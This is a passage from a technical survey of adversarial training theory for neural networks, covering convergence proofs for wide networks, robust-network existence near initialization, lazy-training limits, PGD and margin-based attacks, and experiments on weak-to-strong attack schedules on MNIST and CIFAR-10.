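So whenever Φ_A exceeds Φ(θ*) by more than e + ηG²/2, the weights move closer to θ*. That can't go on forever, because a squared distance cannot fall below zero. Adding up T steps and dividing by 2ηT gives

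(1/T) Σ_t Φ_A(θ_t) ≤ Φ(θ*) + ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²/(2ηT) + e + ηG²/2.

At least one step does no worse than the average, so the theorem follows once the last three terms add up to at most τ.

The step size and the number of steps follow from two of these terms. For the deep network, G² is of order mH² and Gao and colleagues take ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² to be at most R²/m. Choosing η = τ/(mH²) makes the last term τ/2, and with T = R²H²/τ² the distance term is also τ/2. A larger step would make the last term too big, and a smaller one would only require more steps. (The tiny factor 1/m in η comes from the way this network scales its weights. If the weights started at size 1, as in the one-layer example, the same updates would have a step size of τ/H².)

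The printed proof contains two slips. Its final line subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, although the line before it gives the correct conclusion. It also takes R/√m as the distance from the start to θ*, but each of the H layers may move that far, so the distance can be √H times larger. Correcting this raises the powers of H in the width and the number of steps but doesn't change the rest of the argument.

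### Where the width comes from

The width has to make the near-convexity error e small. ReLU units make this harder, because the jumps in their gradient can break even weak convexity. In a wide network near its start, only a small fraction of the units switch, and each contributes little to the output. Gao and colleagues bound the resulting error by a quantity of order

m^(−1/6) R^(4/3) H^(5/2) √(log m).

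The required widths are enormous because this error falls like m^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many units. In the one-layer network with smooth activation, the error falls like 1/√m, and halving it takes four times as many.

The bound must also hold at every input an attack might produce. Theorists had already proved near-linearity for ordinary training, but only at the n training inputs, which are fixed before the weights are drawn. An attacked input depends on the weights and can be any point in the perturbation set. Gao and colleagues first show that a small change in the input has the same effect on the later layers as a small change in the first trainable matrix, so the existing bounds hold in a small neighbourhood of any fixed input. They then cover the whole sphere with such neighbourhoods. The number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with d, but the probability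 of failure in each one shrinks exponentially with a power of m. A width of order d² is more than enough for the shrinking probability to outweigh the growing number of neighbourhoods.

### What the proof never uses

The proof works however weak the attack is, because the inequality for θ* holds at every point of X_i. The attack also doesn't need to be continuous, because the proof compares θ_t with θ* at the same fixed inputs and never compares the attack's outputs for two different networks. If the attack's output jumps after a tiny change in the weights, Φ_A is discontinuous in θ, but each step still uses the ordinary gradient of the loss with that step's inputs held fixed.

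Training a very wide network converges against any attack because the proof only requires g_t to be the gradient of the average loss at the inputs x̂_i with those inputs held fixed, which is how g_t is defined. This is also why the proof doesn't need Danskin's theorem. The earlier proofs followed Φ or its Moreau envelope, so they had to show that the gradient at the attacked inputs was nearly a gradient or subgradient of Φ. The same argument handled ties between maximisers when the loss was convex in θ, but here it bounds the loss at whatever inputs the attack produces.

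The idea comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions against an opponent. In each round, a learner picks parameters, the opponent picks a loss function, and the learner incurs the loss and takes a gradient step. If the losses are convex, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, whatever losses the opponent picks. In adversarial training, the attack is the opponent, and the losses are only almost convex, so the network must be wide to keep the error small. A formal verifier that returns points in the perturbation sets would also work as the opponent.

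### Two layers without projection

Practitioners do not project the weights onto a ball, and Gao and colleagues' second theorem removes this step. It covers the one-layer form given earlier (usually called a two-layer network, because it has two layers of weights) with a smooth activation function. The units start in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs a_j, so that the output is zero at the start. The ball now contains the networks whose weights lie within a total distance R of the start. If m is at least of order R⁴/τ², η is of order τ, and training runs for about √m/η steps, the same conclusion holds:

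min_t Φ_A(θ_t) ≤ Φ(θ*) + τ.

Without a projection, the weights might wander off to where the network is no longer almost linear. The near-convexity error is now proportional to ‖θ_t − θ*‖²/√m, so the recursion becomes

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ (1 + cη/√m)‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η(Φ_A(θ_t) − Φ(θ*)) + c′η²

for constants c and c′. Over √m/(cη) steps, the factor in the first bracket can multiply the squared distance by at most about 2.72, the base of the natural logarithm.

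If the weights stay within 3R of the start, adding up the steps works as before. If they leave this region at some step, they are then at least 2R from θ*. They began at most R from it, so the squared distance has grown from at most R² to at least 4R², a factor of at least 4. The bracket accounts for only a factor of 2.72. The rest of the growth must come from the other terms, which can add to the distance only if Φ_A was already below Φ(θ*), or within about c′η/2 of it, at some earlier step. Training has therefore already succeeded by the time the weights leave the region.

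For deep networks, Gao and colleagues conjecture that the projection is unnecessary in practice, and they expect that a smooth activation function would make it unnecessary in the proof too.

### What the numbers look like

The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so the following figures set every constant to 1 and show only orders of magnitude.

| | Deep ReLU, with projection | Two-layer, smooth activation |
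|---|---|---|
| Values chosen | R = 1, H = 2, τ = 0.1 | R = 10, τ = 0.1 |
| Width m | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 10⁶ |
| Step size η | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Steps T | 400 | 10,000 |

Each of the deep network's two matrices has m² entries, so the network would have about 8.6 × 10²³ trainable weights, which is too many to build. The two-layer network would have 784 million trainable weights on MNIST, which is large for handwritten digits but feasible.

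The comparison favors the deep network because its R is smaller. With R = 10, its width would be a billion times larger. Halving the target τ also multiplies the deep network's width by 128, compared with 4 for the two-layer network.

Even a width of 6.6 × 10¹¹ may be too low. Requiring the near-convexity error to be at most τ gives a width of R⁸H¹⁵(log m)³/τ⁶. The theorem replaces the cubed logarithm with an extra factor of RH/τ, which is valid when that factor is large. In this example the factor is only 20, while the cubed natural logarithm of m is about 20,000. Keeping the logarithm raises the width to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵.

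These widths are sufficient for the proof, but they are little guide to how wide a network must be for training to converge in practice. The number of steps is more realistic, since it doesn't grow with n or d, and a few hundred or a few thousand passes over the data is close to what people run.

### An attack that does nothing

The theorems also cover an attack that returns every training input unchanged. In that case, they guarantee only that ordinary training brings the loss on clean inputs within τ of Φ(θ*), which provides no robustness.

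*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies regression on clean data in the same kernel regime. It proves that if a wide network is trained until it fits the data perfectly, its adversarial risk (the expected worst-case error on new inputs) can diverge as the number of examples grows. If training stops early, the risk instead falls at the best possible rate. The result is about new inputs rather than the training set, but it shows that width alone cannot make up for training without an attack.

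A real attack can fail in the same way, as it did in the earlier example where it stayed stuck at x = −1. The loss there, x² + (0.2 + θ)x, is linear in θ, so near-convexity holds with e = 0. The smallest robust loss is 1, at θ = −0.2. Φ_A was below 1 from the first step, so the guarantee held throughout, even as the network became steadily less robust.

Gao and colleagues correctly say that a stronger attack during training makes the guarantee stronger. The inequality Φ_A ≤ Φ(θ*) + τ is the same for every attack, but when the attack is stronger, a low Φ_A is better evidence that Φ is low.

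### The best step and the last step

Both theorems bound the smallest Φ_A over the run, so the last network may be worse. The proof of the deep theorem also bounds its average over steps. If Φ(θ*) is close to zero and the loss is never negative, an average of at most τ means that at most a tenth of the steps can have Φ_A above 10τ, though the final step could be one of them.

The best step is easy to find, because training already computes the loss at the attacked inputs. But choosing the step with the lowest Φ_A is risky when the attack's strength varies during the run, because the lowest value may come from a step at which the attack happened to fail, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Running a stronger attack on the saved networks after training would make the choice safer.

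Some later work covers the end of training. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) analyses inputs made of patches, only some of which carry the signal for the class. It bounds the adversarial training loss at every step t after an initial phase of T₁ steps by a quantity of order 1/(η(t − T₁ + 1)), up to logarithmic factors. This is a much stronger kind of guarantee than a bound on the best step, but it relies on a specific model of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues assume almost nothing about the data in their convergence theorems.

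### Later proofs for ReLU networks

Zhang and colleagues remove the projection for two-layer ReLU networks, again for any attack. They state their result for the average of Φ_A over the run. Instead of forcing the weights to stay near the start, they add up how far the steps could possibly take them. In their scaling, the gradient for each unit has length at most m^(−1/3). With η of order τm^(−1/3) and T of order R²/τ², no unit's weights can therefore move further than about R²/(τm^(2/3)). Their near-linearity argument allows a movement of m^(−5/8). The first quantity is below the second when m^(1/24) is at least R²/τ, which is why the width they need is

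m ≥ max{ n⁸, (Rn/τ)^(24/11), (R²/τ)²⁴ }, up to a constant.

With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the last term is 10²⁴. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the first term is about 4 × 10³⁷. These widths are polynomial, but no more practical than those of Gao and colleagues. The paper's main advance is showing that a network of polynomial width has a robust network near its starting point.

The same calculation suggests that Gao and colleagues could have dropped the projection in the deep case too. Their steps can move each layer by at most about R²√H/(τ√m), so a ball with R²√H/τ in place of R would contain the weights throughout training. In the numerical example, this raises R from 1 to about 14 and multiplies the required width by roughly 2 × 10¹⁰.

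Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, handle the problem by stopping training once the weights of a two-layer ReLU network have moved more than a set distance, or when time runs out. They then keep the weights from the step with the lowest robust training loss. Their theorem bounds the robust loss on new inputs, which Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do not attempt to bound. As n grows, a network with suitable settings and a width of only √n approaches the lowest robust loss any classifier could achieve.

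Extra width helps the optimisation half of the proof, but it also increases the bound on the gap between training and test loss when the perturbations have a fixed size. The width therefore has to grow more slowly than the number of examples, which is part of the reason it is small.

Li and Telgarsky assume an optimal attack, which the other two papers do not. They leave open whether training with PGD could give a similar guarantee against optimal attacks, or at least against PGD itself. On the training set, Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies the guarantee against PGD, relative to the best robust network nearby. The difficulty is extending it to new inputs.

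Li and Telgarsky also write that Gao and colleagues' result cannot handle perturbations whose size stays constant as the width increases. This limitation doesn't seem to apply to the proof described here, because the neighbourhoods cover the entire sphere and the perturbation sets can be arbitrarily large.

### Narrower networks and larger steps

*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) avoids both gradient descent and the random start by replacing adversarial training with a convex optimisation problem. Once the width passes a threshold, the value of the convex problem is an upper bound on the value of the original, and its solution can be converted back into network weights. An upper bound is safer to minimise than Φ_A, but the method applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

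Fitting the data robustly may take far less width than the training proofs require. But the title result of *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) is about which networks exist, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds them.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that ordinary gradient descent, without an attack, finds the robust solution extremely slowly on a two-layer ReLU network with only two hidden units. The network approaches the largest possible robust margin, but after t steps its distance from that margin is of order 1/ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The paper argues that wider networks are unlikely to be faster, because they can contain the same slow dynamics. Even if that is right, it doesn't conflict with Gao and colleagues'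 few hundred steps, since a network can reach a low loss long before it reaches the largest margin.

The theorems also require small steps. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses larger steps for a linear predictor with logistic loss. There the loss is exactly convex in the weights and the worst-case perturbation has a simple formula, so the analysis doesn't have to rely on near-linearity or account for an inexact attack.

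### Do real networks stay near the start?

The proofs rely on the kernel staying nearly constant during training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) tracked the kernel during adversarial training and found that it passes through three distinct stages, so that condition did not hold there. The paper does not explain why the stages occur.

This is consistent with the theorems, since the networks in such experiments are far narrower than the theorems require. But the convergence people observe in practice probably has some other explanation, at least in part. The inequality for θ* holds for any network and any attack, so it would still hold at realistic widths, but near-convexity might not. A proof for those widths would need another reason why the gradient at the attacked inputs points, on average, towards a more robust network.

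## When does low loss against the attack mean that the network is robust?

The convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues bounds Φ_A, the loss at the inputs the attack returned. To get from there to the worst-case loss, one has to add back what the attack missed. Write γ̄(θ) for the value gap averaged over the training examples, which equals Φ(θ) − Φ_A(θ). At a step where the theorem's guarantee holds,

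Φ(θ_t) = Φ_A(θ_t) + γ̄(θ_t) ≤ Φ(θ*) + τ + γ̄(θ_t).

The network has a low robust loss if three quantities are small: the smallest robust loss within reach of the starting weights, Φ(θ*); the optimisation error, τ; and the average value gap at the final weights, γ̄. Extra width and extra steps make τ small. But Φ(θ*) depends on the data and on how far the weights may move, and γ̄ depends on how well the attack does against the final network.

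The value gap can be large even when training has driven Φ_A below Φ(θ*), as in the earlier example where the attack was stuck at x = −1.

### Is there a robust network near the start?

Gao and colleagues argue in two stages that Φ(θ*) can be small. They treat the labels as numbers, with a loss of zero when the output equals the label. First they assume that some function in the neural tangent kernel's function space is nearly correct on every perturbation set. This space is roughly the set of functions that an infinitely wide network can reach by moving its weights a finite total distance. The assumption is plausible for kernels that can approximate any continuous function, if perturbation sets with different labels don't overlap.

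Then they copy that function into a finite network by shifting each unit's random weight vector by an amount of order 1/√m. The weights move a total distance R, which depends on the data, the perturbation sets and τ, but not on the width. A width of order R⁴/τ² is enough.

The paper gives the size of R explicitly for quadratic ReLU units, which output max(0, z)². The required width is of order τ^−(d+1), times a logarithm. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 input coordinates and τ = 0.1, that is 10³⁰⁷³ units if one sets the unspecified constants to 1.

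The exponent comes from the difference between average and worst-case error. The underlying approximation result controls the squared error averaged over the whole sphere, whereas an attack searches for the worst input. A function of bounded slope that is wrong by τ at one input is also wrong on a patch around it, of radius proportional to τ. That patch covers a share of the sphere of order τ^(d−1), so it adds only about τ² · τ^(d−1) = τ^(d+1) to the average squared error. To rule out the patch, the average squared error has to be smaller than that, and the number of units needed grows in inverse proportion to this error.

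Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the capacity that robust fitting requires. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Some classes of networks with a VC dimension of order n log n can fit any n points exactly. But a class that can robustly fit any n disjoint balls of radius r must have a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the input dimension.

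The proof builds n/2 tight clusters of d points each. For every labelling, a hyperplane through each cluster separates its positive points from its negative ones. If the cluster is small enough compared with r, two disjoint balls of radius r, one on each side of the hyperplane, can cover the positive and negative points respectively. This gives n balls in all, so a class that can fit any n balls can label all nd/2 points in any way.

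For CIFAR-10, nd/2 is about 77 million. A two-layer network of width m has about md weights, and its VC dimension exceeds that by at most a logarithmic factor, so the bound requires a width of roughly n, up to logarithmic factors. The width used in the existence proof is far larger. The lower bound also concerns worst-case datasets. A linear classifier has a VC dimension of only about d, yet it can be perfectly robust on a dataset that is linearly separable with a large enough margin.

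### Polynomial width for well-separated data

Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on d by assuming that the training examples are far apart. Let every input have length 1, let b be the smallest distance between any two training examples, and define

s = b(b − 2r).

The existence theorem shows that if s is positive, then with high probability over the random initialization, some two-layer ReLU network near that initialization has Φ ≤ τ. The network's width is polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/s), and R is polynomial in (n/τ)^(1/s).

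The squared distance between two inputs of length 1 is 2 minus twice their inner product, so a larger inner product means the inputs are closer. An input in the perturbation set of x_i has an inner product of at least 1 − r²/2 with x_i. It lies at least b − r from every other training example x_j, so its inner product with x_j is at most 1 − (b − r)²/2. These two bounds differ by s/2.

Now take a step function that is 1 above the space and 0 below it, and replace it with a polynomial q that is nearly 1 and nearly 0 in the same places. The function

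f(x) = Σ_i y_i q(⟨x_i, x⟩)

then gives almost exactly y_i throughout the perturbation set of x_i, because every other term nearly vanishes. A polynomial of inner products is something a wide ReLU network can represent near its start, and the bound on the weights depends on the degree and coefficients of q rather than on d. A narrower space requires a steeper polynomial, of degree

(24/s) · ln(48n/τ).

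A polynomial requirement can still be impractical. For inputs spread uniformly in high dimension, b is about 1.22, and Zhang and colleagues take r = 0.05 as the largest radius commonly used in practice. Then s is about 1.38, and with n = 50,000 and τ = 0.1 the degree is about 296. The paper's bound on the coefficients, 2 to the power of six times the degree, is about 10⁵³⁵, and R depends on this bound. If R is that large, the term (R²/τ)²⁴ in their width requirement for training exceeds 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is far worse than 10³⁰⁷³. The paper's advance is in how the requirement grows with d when the separation stays fixed.

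The exponent 1/s is also sensitive to the distance between the closest pair of examples. If two images lie 0.2 apart, s falls to 0.02 and 1/s rises from about 0.7 to 50. This happens even if both images have the same label, when their closeness doesn't harm robustness. Zhang and colleagues found few very close pairs in a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images. They suggest dropping such examples and counting them as errors. They also acknowledge that the exponent remains as r shrinks to zero, although ordinary training has no such requirement.

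The paper's abstract describes convergence to "low robust training loss", but only the existence theorem bounds Φ directly. The training theorem bounds Φ_A, where A is the attack used in training, and a low Φ_A implies a low Φ only if that attack has a small value gap. Separation of the data addresses the first term of the decomposition but does not affect the third.

### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

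Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that two-layer ReLU networks near a random start are not robust. In lazy training, the weights hardly move. The starting weights are Gaussian, and the output signs are random and independent. For any given input of length 1, with high probability a single gradient step of length about 1/√d changes the predicted label for all networks whose weight vectors each lie within C₀/√m of the start at once, where C₀ is a fixed constant.

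So for any data distribution on the sphere, every such network, including those produced by adversarial training, has a robust error of at least 90%. The bound applies to both training images and new ones.

The reason is that a random network's output is of order 1, while its gradient with respect to the input has length of order √d. Moving each weight vector by C₀/√m changes the output by at most C₀ and leaves most of the gradient unchanged. A function with a value of order 1 and a slope of order √d reaches zero within a distance of order 1/√d, provided that the slope doesn't change much along the way. For ReLU units, proving that the slope doesn't change much is the hard part.

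The theorem requires the network's width to be between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. If the constants are 1, no width satisfies both bounds until d reaches about three million. For MNIST, where d = 784, the lower bound is 8.8 million units and the upper bound is 141. The experiments are therefore better evidence for ordinary images.

Those experiments used MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with PGD training that projected each weight vector back into its ball after every step. With C₀ = 10 and 1,000 units, robust accuracy fell abruptly to zero once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d, across image sizes from 25 to 784 pixels.

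Can this be squared with the existence proofs? Three differences matter.

The existence proofs fix the perturbation radius r, while the lazy-training theorem uses a radius that depends on d. If the constant 5 carried over to CIFAR-10, the threshold radius would be 0.09, above the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues consider. At r = 0.05, a conflict would arise only for d above 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues let each weight vector move by up to R/m^(2/3), but their weights start √m times smaller than those in the lazy-training theorem. In the theorem's units, that distance is R/m^(1/6), while the theorem allows C₀/√m. Even with R = C₀, the distance they allow is larger by a factor of m^(1/3), which is 100 for a million units. The learned part of the output can then be larger than the random part by the same factor, so the steep random function no longer determines the prediction.

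**The starting weights** separate the theorem from Gao and colleagues' result, because each weight vector in that result does move by only R/√m. (Unlike C₀, R can grow with d.) Wang, Mianjy and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues assume a robust function exists, and suggest that this assumption may be false. In suggesting this, they treat some differences between the two settings as potentially unimportant, including that Gao and colleagues start the units in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs.

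The pairing turns out to be decisive. It cancels the random function at the start, and the steep slope along with it. Pick any unit vector v and any positive number k. In each pair, move the positive unit's weights from w to w + kv/√m and the negative unit's to w − kv/√m. With t = k⟨v, x⟩/√m, the pair now contributes

σ(⟨w, x⟩ + t) − σ(⟨w, x⟩ − t).

Since σ never decreases, each pair's contribution is either zero or of the same sign as ⟨v, x⟩. The network therefore makes the same prediction as the linear classifier v, as long as at least one contribution is nonzero. The number k affects only the size of the scores. So if a linear classifier is robust on the data, some network arbitrarily close to a paired start is just as robust, and the lazy-training theorem cannot extend to paired starts.

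In another experiment, with d = 784 and perturbations of length 0.2, robust accuracy against PGD jumped from zero to 100% once each weight vector could move slightly further than 25/√m. For 1,000 units that distance is about 0.8, and the weight vectors start with a length of about 28. The result therefore shows that C₀ has to be large enough, which is a much weaker requirement than having the units move far, although Wang, Mianjy and colleagues take it as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

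### When the value gap is zero

For a linear classifier with two labels, the third term of the decomposition vanishes. Let the score be ⟨w, x⟩ and the label y be +1 or −1, so that the margin is y⟨w, x⟩. Each coordinate contributes separately, as in the derivation of FGSM, so the worst margin on an l-infinity ball is

y⟨w, x⟩ − r‖w‖₁.

For a linear classifier with weights w, FGSM finds the worst-case margin within ℓ∞ radius r, which is the clean margin minus r‖w‖₁, because the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of yw at every input. Suppose w = (3, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = +1, so the clean margin is 2 and ‖w‖₁ is 4. At r = 0.3, FGSM returns (0.7, 1.3), where the margin is 0.8, so the classifier is robust on this example. At r = 0.6, it returns (0.4, 1.6), where the margin is −0.4. The prediction can first flip at r = 0.5, where the worst-case margin reaches zero.

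Here Φ_A equals Φ, the loss is exactly convex in w, and the only remaining question is whether a robust linear classifier exists for the data.

### PGD on a two-layer network

Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023) tries to control the value gap for a nonlinear network by analysing PGD itself. Its guarantee covers two-layer networks of any width, with any bounded initialization and leaky ReLU units, which output z when z is positive and cz when it is negative, for some slope c between 0 and 1. The perturbation sets are Euclidean balls of radius r. The data must be linearly separable with a margin ρ greater than r, meaning that some unit vector v satisfies y⟨v, x⟩ ≥ ρ for every example, so a robust classifier exists by assumption.

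Mianjy and Arora change the loss that the attack maximises. Let z be the margin, the label times the network's output. Cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−z)). They reflect this function about the origin, which gives −log(1 + e^z), and run PGD on the reflected loss. The outer step still uses ordinary cross-entropy.

Both losses fall as z rises, so with two labels they have the same maximisers, but PGD takes a different path on each. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to z is −1/(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when the network is confidently right. At z = 5 it is −0.007, while the slope of the reflected loss is −0.993. The reflected attack therefore moves quickly where the ordinary attack barely moves, and it slows down only after it has fooled the network.

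Reflection also makes the objective concave in z, as the proof requires. Gao and colleagues use convexity to track the distance from θ_t to the best robust network, while Mianjy and Arora use concavity to track the distance from PGD's current point to a successful attack x*. Because the network isn't linear, the gradient at the current point gives an inaccurate estimate of the score at x*. The error comes only from units that switch between the two points, and it is harmless if x* fools the network by a wide enough margin.

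To state the result, scale the output weights to ±1/√m and let p(x) be the probability that the network gives the wrong label at x. Suppose the score at x* is wrong by at least 2r(1 − c)‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the trained weights. Then the best point x̂ found in K steps of PGD, with step size 1/‖θ‖², satisfies

p(x*) ≤ 2p(x̂) + 4r²‖θ‖²/K.

Since p(x*) is at least 1/2, p(x̂) is at least about 1/4 for large K. PGD may therefore fail to find an input that the network misclassifies, but it finds one where the network is uncertain, and training on that input still helps.

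In the outer loop, training provably lowers the expected wrong-label probability at the attacked inputs below any ε, whatever the attack. This takes on the order of 1/((ρ − r)²c²ε²) single-example updates, and each update needs on the order of r²‖θ‖²/ε PGD steps. Together, the two parts bound the share of new inputs on which an attack can succeed by the required margin.

For a linear network (c = 1) with inputs of length at most 1, ρ = 0.2, r = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 6.2 million updates to bring the robust error down to at most 10%. Each update takes 1.6‖θ‖² PGD steps. Because the weights can grow during training, the total number of PGD steps is of order 1/((ρ − r)⁴ε⁵) in the worst case.

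For nonlinear networks, however, the required margin removes most of the guarantee. With this scaling, the score changes by at most ‖θ‖ per unit of distance, so if the network classifies x correctly, no attack within distance r can make the score wrong by more than r‖θ‖. But the theorem counts an attack only if the score is wrong by 2r(1 − c)‖θ‖. This threshold is at least r‖θ‖ whenever the slope c is 1/2 or less, and slopes in practice are usually far below 1/2. The theorem then counts only attacks on inputs that the network already misclassifies without any perturbation, so it guarantees only accuracy on clean inputs.

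Mianjy and Arora note that reducing the output weights can make the threshold arbitrarily low. But this also shrinks every score by the same factor, so the theorem covers no additional attacks. The theorem gives a complete robustness guarantee for c = 1, a partial one for c between 1/2 and 1, and none for other values of c.

The experiments are more informative. They used ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, trained on MNIST zeros and ones and then attacked with PGD in a Euclidean ball of radius 2. The table gives the share of test images misclassified under attack.

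| Training | Error under PGD | Error under reflected PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 25.6% |
| On PGD inputs | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| On reflected PGD inputs | 0.0% | 0.8% |

In the first row, the ordinary attack makes a fragile network look almost perfectly robust. The vanishing slope is probably the cause, because reflection made no difference to FGSM, which uses the gradient's sign but not its length. On CIFAR-10, reflection had hardly any effect: with r = 8/255 and 16 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.8% when training with reflection and 48.9% without it.

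### What the attack should maximise

With more than two labels, the attack's objective can change which input it finds, as well as the steps it takes to get there. Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre, Cevher and colleagues argue that the standard attack is wrong to maximise cross-entropy. After rescaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. Minimising this bound is sound when training the network, because the error can't exceed it. But maximising it doesn't guarantee that the attack causes a misclassification, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

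Even an attack that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy can miss a counterexample. This happens in a version of a toy problem that Mianjy and Arora use for a grid search, without their additional limit on each coordinate. The network returns its input as the scores of three labels, the input is (3, 2, 1), and the first label is correct. The attack can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.7078, which is just enough to flip the label. The point (2.499, 2.5, 1) is a counterexample, with a cross-entropy of 0.800. But the cross-entropy is largest near (2.45, 2.43, 1.12), where it is 0.808 and the network still predicts the first label. Reaching that maximum uses part of the allowed distance to raise the third score, which increases the loss without bringing the prediction any closer to flipping.

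If the correct label has the highest of K scores, its probability is at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy loss is at most log K. Robey and his co-authors' statement that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the error is zero therefore doesn't hold for cross-entropy. At any misclassified input, the loss is at least log 2. The input that maximises cross-entropy can thus be classified correctly while another allowed input is misclassified only if the largest loss is between log 2 and log K. With ten labels, that range is 0.69 to 2.30, and with two labels it is the single value log 2.

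The same calculation shows that the share of training examples with a counterexample is at most Φ/log 2, so a low enough Φ guarantees robustness. This limits their second claim, that training against this attack does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. Their objection matters for networks whose robust loss stays high, as it does on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy is often around 50%.

Their remedy is to have the attack maximise the margin by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's. The attack looks for the input that maximises this margin for each wrong label, then keeps the one with the largest margin. If the largest margin is positive, that input is a counterexample; otherwise, no counterexample exists. The network still trains on the input with cross-entropy, so the attack and the training no longer optimise the same quantity.

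The attack has to try every wrong label, which for ten labels means nine searches instead of one. Mianjy and Arora show why one can't save time by targeting only the most likely wrong label. Suppose three labels have scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, and the input is (1, 0). The second label has the second-highest score, but its score can't exceed the first label's within a distance of 0.3. The third label has the lowest score at the input, but at (1, 0.3) it has the highest, with 3 against the first label's 2.

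Robey and his co-authors report that the margin attack matches AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), describes such a comparison, in which the margin attack used 30 iterations and one restart, while AutoAttack used 100 iterations and five restarts.

If an attack actually maximised the margin, the value gap would no longer matter for classification. The attack would find a counterexample wherever one exists, so the share of non-robust examples would be at most Φ_A/log 2. The convergence theorem for wide networks applies to any attack, so it would bound that share by (Φ(θ*) + τ)/log 2. But the guarantee requires the global maximum of the margin for each wrong label. For a deep network, the margin also has many local maxima, and gradient ascent can stop at one that is not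 the global maximum.

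## What do experiments show about weak attacks and step sizes?

A weaker attack can only worsen the convergence bounds, because their floor rises with the attack's error. But Wang and colleagues got better results in training networks when they used a weaker attack early in the run.

In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using ten-step PGD with r = 8/255, and measured the first-order gap δ of the attacked inputs at epochs 10, 60 and 100. The gaps were much smaller at epoch 10 than later. The researchers suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. This made the final network more robust. It also made the gaps left by PGD late in training smaller, with over 35% of them between 0 and 0.1, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout.

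Their full algorithm, which tightens the permitted gap gradually, gave these accuracies on test images:

| Network | Attack in training | No attack | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | Strong throughout | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight-layer | Weak, then strong | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide ResNet | Strong throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Weak, then strong | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

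The gains shrink from 2.4 and 2.9 points to 0.9 and 0.5 under C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that targets the margin instead of the cross-entropy. The 0.5-point gain is about the size of the sampling error in one accuracy measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

On the small network, the gain under PGD comes entirely from better accuracy on clean images. Of the images the network classified correctly without an attack, about 60% stayed correct under PGD after ordinary adversarial training, and about 59% after the weak-to-strong schedule. On the wide network, this share rose from 52% to 57%, but the baseline figures match those that *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) attributes to Mądry and colleagues' own paper, so the baseline was probably not rerun alongside the new method.

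Small differences under PGD also depend on how many iterations the attack runs. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reran two of AutoAttack's component attacks on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet images, with a much higher iteration limit. The attacks often found their best point only after passing the default limit.

For other weak-to-strong schedules, the evidence for saving computation is stronger than the evidence for improving robustness. Wang and colleagues also tested an older method that increases the number of PGD steps during training. On the small network, it reached 40.12% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the baseline, and did slightly worse under C&W. Ye and colleagues, who move from a few large PGD steps to many small ones, report similar or slightly better robustness in a third to a half of the training time.

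### Why the theorem does not predict the gain

The floor in Wang and colleagues' theorem is an upper bound that grows in proportion to δ, so the theorem allows a worse result when δ is larger but does not imply one.

The theorem also takes δ as given and does not relate the gap at one epoch to the gap at another, but in the experiment, using FGSM early lowered the gaps that PGD left later. Finally, the theorem concerns the gradient of the training loss, whereas the accuracies come from test images, so a schedule can do better on test images without minimising Φ any better.

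An attack that is weak in theory may also find nearly as high a loss as a stronger attack early in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, again with r = 8/255. For roughly the first 22 epochs, the average loss found by PGD was at most 5% higher than that found by FGSM.

FGSM did so well because the network was still close to linear in its input. They measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point of its perturbation set. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear, and in their networks it started at about 0.85. If the network of Wang and colleagues behaved similarly, FGSM left only a very small value gap during its 20 epochs. That would explain why weak early attacks do no harm, but not why they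 would help.

### Catastrophic overfitting

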